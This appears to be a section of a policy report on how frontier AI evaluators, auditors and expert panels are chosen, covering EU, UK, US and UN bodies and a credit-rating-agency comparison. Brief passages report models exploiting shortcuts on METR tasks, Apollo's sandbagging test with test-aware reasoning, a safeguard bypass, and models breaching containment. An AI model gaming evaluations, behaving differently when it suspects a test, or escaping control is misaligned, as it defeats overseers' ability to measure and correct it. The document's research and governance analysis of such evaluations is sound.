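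Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should develop tests of whether a model could give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because these tests might involve classified information and full access to the model. Testing only whether a model makes publicly available information easier to use requires biologists but little access to the model. For these tests, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend funding several outside groups, and perhaps also requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can check.

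The first step favours established evaluators on the most dangerous subjects, because few newcomers have clearances or access. The second could help newcomers on other subjects, particularly if governments pay them. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that governments publish clear paths to accreditation and negotiate access on evaluators' behalf. They acknowledge that meetings to agree on good practice do little for newcomers if only established organisations can attend, but think that quality would suffer without some gatekeeping.

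Some of the people who wrote these criteria worked for Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British institute, all of which appear in the sample of evaluators above. Their experience makes the criteria more practical but also gives these people an interest in rules that reward experience.

### Levels of assurance and access

Brundage and colleagues focus on how much a reader can trust an audit. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4:

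- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. This matches the best current practice.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information and covers risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** would require auditors to take still less on trust. It is not yet feasible.
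- **AAL-4** would be continuous and thorough enough to rule out significant deception by the company. It is also not yet feasible.

They also propose protections for auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and the AI industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

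Shopping around for an auditor can greatly improve a company's chance of a clean report, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a system has a serious flaw that each auditor independently has a 50 percent chance of missing. A company that must accept the first auditor's report has a 50 percent chance of a clean result, but one that can privately try five auditors and publish the best report has a 97 percent chance. Developers gained a similar advantage by testing many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena.

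Standard terms would help newcomers by giving them the same contract as an established auditor. Waiting periods could hinder them at first, because many people qualified to start an audit firm now work for AI developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller organisations combine their expertise through subcontracting or joint bids, which would make it easier for a specialist in one risk to enter the market.

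The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers who sign its safety chapter to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, with some exceptions (Appendix 3.5). To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The developer finds and appoints the evaluators. If it finds nobody suitable through an early search, such as a public call, it can go ahead without an outside evaluator.

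The experience requirement favours evaluators that developers have already given access. A public call would help newcomers find out about the work, but it is an optional way to search for evaluators.

The code also requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose an access level for each of these terms.

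| Access level | What evaluators get | Matching term in the code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, with minimal information about the model | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | A limited view of the model's internals, with substantial information | State of the art | A large increase in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including the ability to retrain the model, with comprehensive information | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

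Under their unofficial interpretation, a developer could satisfy the code with AL1 for a low-risk model, and nearly any competent laboratory could work with AL1. AL3 requires much more trust and security, so it would favour governments and established evaluators unless developers provided secure rooms or software that newcomers could use.

### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026 and hopes it will inform national and international standards. The playbook recommends that evaluators specify whether they are measuring a model's maximum ability, comparing models or testing safeguards. It then recommends that they describe the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a task, because it can change the result.

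Evaluators should also check for known errors. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled human about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted successes in which the model had exploited shortcuts. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52 percent of these cases its reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the comparison cases. Apollo could see this only because OpenAI had shared the model's reasoning.

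These recommendations are sensible, and Apollo's result illustrates how much an evaluator depends on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own agent software. Part of Codex is open source, so newcomers can use it cheaply, but thorough testing is expensive. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on text that models could process in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. An evaluator without much money might therefore underestimate a model's abilities.

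The playbook covers how to test and report but has no rule for choosing the evaluator. If standards bodies adopted it as it is, they would improve evaluations without changing who gets to do them.

### The unpublished American framework

A government can also choose who examines a model, but its choices may be no easier to check. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the framework's tests measure whether models can carry out cyberattacks.

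Under the order, government officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models the framework covers, and they approve "trusted partners", organisations that get a covered model before the public does. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the director of the National Security Agency helps both to set the standard and to judge whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the government checks the result, and the order contains no criteria for trusted partners.

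*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August. Only companies in the process would receive the details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). Officials also told the companies that the government would not yet ask for tests of open-weight models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

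Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued four parts of the government on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out Protect Democracy's argument that officials were deciding which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework.

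The government refused on 30 October, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the legal grounds:

- **National security:** disclosure could cause "grave damage".
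- **Cybersecurity law:** a 2015 law protects information that companies share about cyber threats.
- **Commercial secrets:** officials derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists.
- **Internal advice:** some records contain legal advice and discussions among officials.

Some secrecy is justified because attackers could learn from a published hacking test which abilities the government considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But the framework is a seven-page document, and participating companies have already learned its details. Officials could probably describe who may take part and how to appeal without revealing the test. The government says it cannot reasonably separate out any part of the framework for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

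The customer lists suggest how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. If officials pick from lists of a developer's customers, a company that has never bought from that developer has little chance of being chosen. Trusted partners are not official evaluators, but they see a model's abilities before anyone else and can prepare for them.

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours large developers. A start-up about to release its first frontier model would not know what the government expects, whereas OpenAI has already taken part. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or confirm participation. The public therefore cannot check whether the process treats a newcomer the same way as OpenAI.

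Liu proposes that NIST write public criteria for trusted partners, and that government-funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the models. These centres cannot take money from the developers, which would remove one conflict of interest. But they already work for the agencies that run the framework, so using them would mostly replace one set of established organisations with another, while public criteria would do more for newcomers.

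### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute has more experience of testing frontier models than most evaluators. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It is publicly funded, so it does not rely on developers' fees. When it tested GPT-5.5, its experts developed one method that bypassed the model's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided.

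However, no British law obliges developers to give the institute access to their unreleased models. The institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Public funding settles who pays an evaluator, but only a legal right of access could stop a developer from setting the timetable.

The institute does help newcomers by publishing Inspect, a free software tool for building and running tests, which Thurnherr and colleagues cite as an example for other governments. METR later moved its tests to Inspect, so a new evaluator that uses it can produce results that are easier to compare with METR's, though it still has to persuade a developer to give it access.

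### Who would approve auditors

American legislators have started to require or license outside checks. Many of their proposals use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. The table draws mainly on the review by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Law or proposal | Who approves the evaluator | Must developers use one? | Likely effect on newcomers |
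|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | The developer hires a qualified third party | Yes, every year from 2028 | Easy to enter the market, but hard to win a contract |
| California SB 813, passed September 2026 | The state's Government Operations Agency | No | A path to recognition, but no guaranteed customers |
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | The state selects up to five for a pilot | No general duty | Favourable to the first five |
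| Ohio HB 628, proposed | The state, through a voluntary licence | No | Open to those with rigorous methods and no industry ties |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft of June 2026 | Mainly CAISI, the government's testing centre | Draft provides for checks on frontier models | Favours national security specialists |
| FRONTIER Act, federal bill as introduced in July 2026 | The Department of Commerce | Yes, every six months for large developers | More work for everyone with a licence |

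Illinois has the strongest duty among the enacted laws but leaves the most important choice, that of the auditor, to developers. They must "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law. A new audit firm needs no licence in the process that Kalkar and colleagues describe, so the law does not formally favour incumbents. But a developer that already employs Accenture or works with METR has little reason to hire an unfamiliar firm. Bond issuers likewise chose and paid the credit rating agencies that assessed them.

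In California, organisations can earn state recognition by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them, so a recognised newcomer may attract no customers. The state also passed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register by 2029.

Connecticut's limit of five would be the most obvious source of concentration if the pilot became permanent. The state could avoid this by raising the limit or requiring all five to reapply when the pilot ends. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether verification organisations would be useful.

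Both federal proposals would have the government choose the evaluators. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes provisions on CAISI and independent verification. CAISI tests models itself, so it would have a technical basis for judging evaluators. But it already has agreements with the leading developers and contacts with companies such as Scale AI, so organisations it knows would have an advantage when applying. Publishing the licensing criteria and the reasons for each refusal would reduce that advantage.

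The FRONTIER Act's six-month rule could help newcomers more than the licence would hinder them. If the rule applied to six developers, they would need 12 assessments a year, and a field of a few dozen small organisations might not have enough staff to do them. Developers would then have to look beyond their usual evaluators, though they could also turn to large consulting firms, which can hire faster than non-profits.

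Kalkar and colleagues object that these laws and bills concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. They want evaluators to examine how models are used in context, since the same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another. Organisations with expertise in discrimination or health would then be more likely to get a licence. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that could benefit from this approach, but it would also bring in evaluators without a long history with frontier developers.

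Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, has proposed an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. If developers appointed its leaders, they would still control evaluators, but through a joint committee instead of individual contracts.

A regulator could assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists proposals for regulators to approve auditors and rotate assignments among them, for public or pooled funds to pay for audits, and for auditors to have a legal right to publish critical findings. Suppose there are ten approved auditors and six developers, and the regulator gives each developer a different auditor at random every year. A newly approved auditor would have a 60 percent chance of work in its first year, and a developer would have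 only a 10 percent chance of getting the same auditor twice in a row.

Rotation conflicts with the case for embedded assessments, because evaluators who leave after a year take their knowledge of the developer's systems with them. Rotating half of a team at a time would preserve some of that knowledge. The regulator could also draw each team from several organisations, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect to become necessary as assessments cover more subjects. New evaluators could then gain experience alongside METR or Apollo without first persuading a developer to choose them.

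## How expert panels are appointed, and who ends up on them

A government can appoint an expert to a panel without a developer's permission, so panels could include people whom developers would never have picked as evaluators. Whether they do depends on who may apply, who chooses and which quotas limit the choice.

### How the Commission chose the Scientific Panel

The EU's Scientific Panel advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI models. The Commission accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025. Its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model evaluation, cyberattacks or measuring the computing power used in training. They could not work for an AI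 provider or have a contract with one, either when they applied or during their term. They also had to declare their jobs, advisory posts and research funding from the previous five years, as well as their current investments.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to be nationals of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Each of these countries gets between one and three members, unless it has no qualified applicant or the limits would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. If two candidates are equally qualified, the European Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

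Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that national governments had to approve the regulation and used that power to demand the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to choose members for their expertise and follow the governments' wishes only where that was justified.

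The European Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Its published list includes at least one national of each of the 27 EU countries, one each from Iceland and Norway, and none from Liechtenstein. Ten members come from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association: two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt and Ukraine.

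The other 50 members make up 83 percent of the panel. One of them is Swiss, and Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA, so only 49 (82 percent) count towards the quota. The minimum was 48, so the Commission could have appointed only one more member who didn't count towards the quota. Seven countries reached the maximum of three members: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

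### What the panel can do

The members recommend a chair and vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Each can serve at most two terms, or four years in total, but the regulation sets no such limit for ordinary panel members. The chair of JTC 21 can serve for six years and then receive any number of extensions.

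The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. Members can issue one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it qualifies as a model with "systemic risk", whose developer has extra legal duties. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The office can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or request changes, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

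Members can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer. The request needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and the AI Office can refuse it.

The Commission controls much of the panel's routine work. It consults the chair, then picks up to two contributors and a rapporteur, who leads the task. Its officials run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. But members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, so the Commission cannot keep a subject off the agenda by not asking about it.

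The panel had some influence on enforcement in its first six months. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

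The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a seat on the panel could let an expert test models without a developer's invitation.

### Passports and workplaces

The panel is very diverse by nationality. Its 60 members come from 37 countries, and the Herfindahl index for nationality is 0.033, the same as if the members were split equally among 30 countries.

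The quotas count members by nationality, not by where they work. Three members have posts at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, but they are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese, so none of them counts towards Germany's limit of three. The panel's chair and two other members belong to the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more are former members of the centre. These five are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so they all count as Europeans under the quota, although the centre is in the UK, which has left the EU.

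Some panel members work outside their own countries. Only one of the three Italians lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. The other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. One of the two Lithuanians, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety in the United States, according to the center's *CAIS Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed* (2026).

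If the quota had counted eight of these members by workplace instead of nationality, the European total would have fallen from 49 to 47, one short of the minimum. The three current Cambridge academics, the Italian at Oxford and Mazeika would no longer have counted as European, while the three researchers in Tübingen would have been added.

Panel members from different countries can also belong to the same research network. ELLIS (2026), a network of AI researchers in Europe, counted ten of its affiliates among the panel's members, a sixth of the panel, with nine nationalities between them. This tie is looser than a shared employer, since the ten work at different universities and institutes, apart from the three in Tübingen.

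The nationality rule therefore hides some institutional concentration, but only a modest amount, since three members from one institute are 5 percent of the panel. The Commission says that most members work in academia, and the others in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. If governments wanted every country to have an expert who knows its language and institutions, the rule probably achieves this only in part, because someone who left for Oxford 15 years ago may know little about how regulators at home work.

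### Panel members who evaluate models

Zenner argued that the panel needed independent evaluators with direct experience of testing what models can do. The Commission appointed several. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, Charlotte Stix has worked on governance there, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests the safeguards on developers' models. Mazeika's employer helped make the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. At least five of the 60 members have ties to organisations that test models or build the tests.

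Developers decide how much access most evaluators get, so the panel's independence rule is important. The rule covers an expert's own employment and contracts. People who work for an evaluator aren't employed by the developer whose models it tests, so the rule doesn't automatically exclude them, even if the evaluator would struggle to operate without the developer's cooperation. The declaration form includes a question about whether the applicant's research organisation has received support from companies in the field, and the Commission publishes the answers of those it appoints.

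The Irish Council for Civil Liberties called for a stricter approach in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). It warned the Commission that AI companies had invested heavily in universities to influence regulators indirectly, and that the panel could be impartial only if it had no conflicts of interest. Zenner replied in effect that this would exclude many of the best people, since they often have research grants or testing contracts from industry. He considers such ties acceptable if enough other members have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

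Zenner's argument is stronger for votes than for drafting. Five members with similar ties can't pass or block an alert unless the other 55 are almost evenly divided. But a rapporteur may write the text that everyone else reacts to, much like the first drafter of a standard. A conflict of interest could do the most damage in these roles, and the regulation requires the Commission to consider conflicts when it assigns the roles.

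### The Advisory Forum

The European Commission appointed a second body, the Advisory Forum, on the same day and selected its 174 members from more than 700 applications. The forum advises on the whole of the AI Act, including standards. Companies can join because the forum is meant to represent different interests. Members can serve two terms of two years.

Five organisations have permanent seats on the Forum: the EU agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The standards bodies will be present whenever the Forum discusses problems with their own standards, while a consumer group that wants to criticise those standards could lose its seat after two years.

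The Forum's membership drew criticism soon after its first meeting, in June 2026. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), whose own nominee has a seat, counted 36 members, or 21 percent, from registered non-profit organisations and argued that this was not the balance the Act requires. It also noted that the selection ended nine months after applications closed. In the meantime, the Forum could not comment on the guidelines for high-risk systems or on the law that postponed the high-risk rules.

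The way the Forum chooses its leaders may offset some of the imbalance in numbers. On 16 November 2026 it elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. One, from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents the non-commercial members, and the other, from the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents the commercial ones. JTC 21 has no equivalent arrangement for its leadership, even though its texts have much more legal weight than the Forum's opinions.

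### The 13 people who drafted the Code of Practice

The AI Office had already given a smaller group of experts a more influential job in September 2024, when it named 13 chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts could apply. The selection criteria were expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance, according to the announcement reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024).

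An opinion article in Euronews (2024) had called the future chairs the "de facto pen holders", and the chairs did write the drafts. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, but their role was to comment on those drafts. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the 13 with developing the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

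The Code had no public enquiry with national votes and no weighted ballot like the one for EN 18286. It took about ten months, compared with 38 for the standard. This faster process made the choice of 13 people matter more than the choice of any 13 members of JTC 21. Three members of the European Parliament questioned the group's international expertise and the timing of the appointments, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

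### Two international panels

Governments and international organisations nominate the expert advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science on general-purpose AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the 30 nations invited to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UN, the EU and the OECD may nominate members. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations and the three organisations each nominated a representative (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

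Britain's guest list for a two-day summit still determined, more than two years later, which governments could put somebody on the panel. This is the clearest case of lock-in among the panels. Reopening the list would take little effort, so it probably persisted more out of convenience than because switching was difficult. The lock-in does limited harm because panel members "provided technical feedback only", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and the other independent experts had full discretion over the content.

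Anyone could apply to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied that autumn, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, about 1.5 percent, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. The members are 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. No country may have more than two members, and only China, Germany and the United States have two.

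The UN's limit has the same weakness as the EU's. Going by the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, eight of the 40 members have posts at universities in the United States, although only two are American. The eight include the members from Iran, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. The panel looks evenly spread across the world by nationality, but it relies quite heavily on American universities.

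The UN also lets AI developers' employees join its panel, as long as they disclose their interests. Members include staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whom the EU's independence rule would have excluded. Including them carries less risk than it would on a panel that can trigger an investigation, because the UN panel writes an annual scientific report and cannot set rules.

### How many names recur

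The EU panel, the UN panel and the group that drafted the Code have 113 seats between them, held by 108 people. Only four people hold more than one seat. All four worked on the Code and now sit on the EU panel, and one of them, Bengio, also sits on the UN panel. Two other drafters of the Code have worked on the International AI Safety Report.

| Person | Posts |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair of the International AI Safety Report, chair of a Code working group, member of the EU panel, co-chair of the UN panel |
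| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair of a Code working group, member of the EU panel |
| Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair of a Code working group, member of the EU panel |
| Matthias Samwald | Chair of a Code working group, member of the EU panel |
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair of a Code working group, member of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel in 2024 |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair of a Code working group, lead writer of the report's 2024 edition |

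Four of the 13 drafters sit on the EU panel, but they fill only four of its 60 seats. Another five members have ties to evaluators and test makers, so at least nine of the 60, or 15 percent, already had an established role in how Europe or the developers judge AI models.

Bengio's four posts reveal less about how panels choose experts than they seem to, because almost any method of choosing AI experts would have put Bengio near the top. The UN describes Bengio as the world's most cited computer scientist, and the other members of the UN panel elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

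### A small field, or the same people chosen again

The overlap could mean that few people are qualified, which would fit the coordination account, or that a first appointment makes the next one more likely, which would fit the lock-in account. A method ecologists use to count animals gives a rough idea of how small the field would have to be to explain the overlap. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

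Four of the Code's 13 drafters are also on the 60-member EU panel. If everyone who was qualified and willing had the same chance of selection, the capture-recapture method used to estimate animal populations would put the field at about 13 × 60 / 4 = 195 people. The same calculation for the EU panel and the 40-member UN panel, which share one member, gives 60 × 40 / 1 = 2,400.

An estimate based on a single shared name is very unreliable, but a large difference would not be surprising. The UN wanted experts in applied AI, ethics and policy, and appointed a journalist and a physicist. The EU call focused on the risks of general-purpose models, a field with far fewer specialists.

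If 195 people applied, the small field could plausibly explain why four drafters are on the panel, but there are other possible explanations. Suppose instead that 600 people applied, including all 13 drafters. If every applicant had the same chance, only one or two drafters would be expected on the panel, and the probability of four or more would be about 3 percent. Having four on the panel would then mean that drafters were about three times as likely to succeed as applicants in general. Zenner wrote only that the call had attracted hundreds of applicants, which is consistent with either figure.

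Even a higher success rate would not prove that the first appointment caused the second. The AI Office may have picked excellent people in 2024, and the Commission may have picked them again in 2026 because they were excellent. Working on the Code also gave the drafters knowledge of it that few others have. Treating that knowledge as a qualification is reasonable, but newcomers have no way to acquire it.

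Limited pay may also deter qualified people from applying, which would make the field look smaller than it is. The Commission can reimburse panel members' travel, but it pays them only when they work as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks that the AI Office has requested. It also expects them to attend meetings regularly and comment on documents. Zenner noted that the vice-chairs who drafted the Code had put in "countless hours". People whose employers allow them that time can apply more easily than freelance researchers can.

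The Commission already has most of the information needed to separate these explanations. Qualified applicants who are not appointed go onto a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave. A list of 20 names would mean that qualified people are scarce, while a list of 300 would mean that the Commission had a wide choice. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the names of the appointed experts but does not mention publishing the reserve list or its length.

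The Commission also knows which of the 13 drafters applied. Four were appointed, so the drafters' success rate could be anywhere from 4 in 13, perhaps no better than other applicants' rate, to a remarkable 100%. Assessors' scores would show whether drafters were appointed more often than other applicants with equal scores, although the scores may include credit for earlier appointments.

The best test would compare people who narrowly won a post with people who narrowly missed one, because the two groups should be about equally good. Thirteen drafters are too few for this, so a researcher would have to combine several selections. Suppose that in total 20 people narrowly won a first post and 20 narrowly missed one. If eight of the winners and two of the others later joined another panel, the first appointment probably helped. If five from each group did, it made no difference, and the same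 people keep being appointed because they are the strongest candidates.

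## What happened when other fields chose their evaluators early

Outside evaluators have been testing frontier models only since about 2023, too recently to show whether a first appointment gives an organisation a lasting position. Credit rating agencies, product testing laboratories and audit firms have much longer histories. American regulators relied on a few chosen rating agencies and testing laboratories, and later opened the work to others. No regulator ever chose the leading audit firms, so their history shows how much concentration can develop without an official decision.

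### How three rating agencies became official

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. John Moody published the first public ratings of bonds in 1909, according to the economist Lawrence White. Poor's Publishing followed in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard merged in 1941 to form S&P. Regulators had already begun to rely on the agencies by 1936, when the office that supervises American national banks barred those banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that this gave private judgements the force of law.

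In June 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, extended the idea to securities brokers. Brokers must hold enough capital to survive losses, and when they calculate their capital, the SEC's rule makes them deduct a percentage of the value of the securities they own. The SEC set a smaller deduction for bonds that a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" had rated as relatively safe. If the deduction were 5 percent for those bonds and 15 percent for others, a broker with $100 million of bonds could count $95 million if a recognised agency had rated them as relatively safe, but only $85 million if the rating came from anyone else.

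The rule did not name the agencies, but a letter the SEC published in March 1976 made clear that it meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch, according to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives. SEC staff had privately expressed serious doubts about the ratings' reliability. White's explanation, which does not rest on archival evidence, is that officials feared a bogus agency would appear and approve low-quality bonds.

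Two of the three agencies, Moody's and S&P, already dominated the business. A 1974 study of municipal bonds, which the archival history cites, found that around 1970, 60 percent of bonds by value had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, 35 percent from Moody's alone, and 5 percent from S&P alone. The historian Richard Sylla therefore regards the SEC's decision as a minor detail. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argues that the decision turned the industry into a cartel by keeping competitors out.

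Research in finance gives Partnoy's view some support. It found that an agency's ratings start to affect companies' borrowing costs soon after the SEC recognises the agency. So the SEC added to an advantage the leading agencies already had, by giving them a recognition that their competitors could not earn in the market.

Competitors found official recognition very hard to get. The Senate Banking Committee's *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* (2006) describes a process with no formal application and no definition of "nationally recognized". SEC staff decided, without the commissioners' formal involvement, through no-action letters, in which they promise not to recommend enforcement against a company that acts as it has described. An agency needed national recognition to get the designation, but could hardly gain that recognition without it. Japan's Rating and Investment Information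 had sought the designation without success for a decade.

The Justice Department warned in 1998 that a proposal to make national recognition a formal requirement would probably create "a nearly insurmountable barrier to new entry". The SEC never adopted the proposal, but it kept the informal version. In 2002 only the original three credit rating agencies remained. By 2005 staff had recognised nine in total, according to the SEC, but mergers had reduced them to five.

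### What the 2006 reform changed

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and the telephone company WorldCom followed in 2002. All three agencies had rated Enron's debt as relatively safe until four days before it defaulted. Congress ordered a study of the industry, and in 2006 it replaced the letters with a registration system that also required the existing agencies to register.

The bill that the Senate committee approved gave the SEC 90 days to register an applicant or begin proceedings to refuse it. The SEC could refuse an agency that lacked the money or management to consistently produce honest ratings, but it could not regulate rating methods. The bill kept part of the old circular requirement, because an applicant needed statements from at least ten large institutional investors that they had used its ratings for the past three years.

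By the end of 2023, ten credit rating agencies were registered, twice as many as before the reform. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still accounted for 94 percent of all current ratings, according to an SEC (2025) staff report, down from 98.8 percent in 2007. The Herfindahl index was 0.37, about what three equal firms would produce.

| What the agencies rate | Share of the three largest | Largest share of any other agency |
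|---|---|---|
| Government securities | 99% | KBRA, 0.6% |
| Financial institutions | 89% | DBRS, 6% |
| Companies | 86% | Egan-Jones, 7% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67% | DBRS, 23% |
| Insurance companies | 59% | A.M. Best, 33% |
| All ratings | 94% | DBRS, 3% |

The overall figure understates the reform's success. Government securities make up 77 percent of all ratings, and without them the three agencies' share is 79 percent. The figure also includes ratings given years ago to bonds that are still in circulation. Smaller agencies have done best where they specialise. A.M. Best has had the most ratings of insurance companies in each of the past ten years, ahead of S&P. DBRS and KBRA have gained ground in asset-backed securities, which pay investors from the payments on a pool of loans or similar assets. DBRS's latest increase, however, came largely from reclassifying its own ratings.

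The three leaders also survived a much bigger failure than Enron. Many mortgage-backed securities that they had rated as relatively safe before the 2008 financial crisis later lost much of their value. Congress responded in 2010 by telling federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. If the coordination account is right that users replace a shared tool once it stops being useful, investors should have moved to other rating agencies in large numbers.

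One reason they did not is that private rules had copied the official ones. Many mutual funds, pension plans and insurers can buy only bonds rated by S&P or Moody's, and sometimes Fitch, according to an opinion article in Open Banker. A widely used bond index that S&P owns has a similar restriction. Changing the SEC's rules could not change investors' contracts. A fund manager who wants to accept a smaller agency's ratings has to persuade clients to amend their guidelines, and a company that issues bonds still needs the ratings that most other funds accept. This is the kind of lock-in Arthur described, since each investor's choice depends on everyone else's.

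Coordination still explains part of the result. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, suggested that investors may prefer to follow a few rating scales, as college admissions offices prefer one or two standard exams. That preference would explain why there are few rating agencies, but not why they are the same ones as in 1976.

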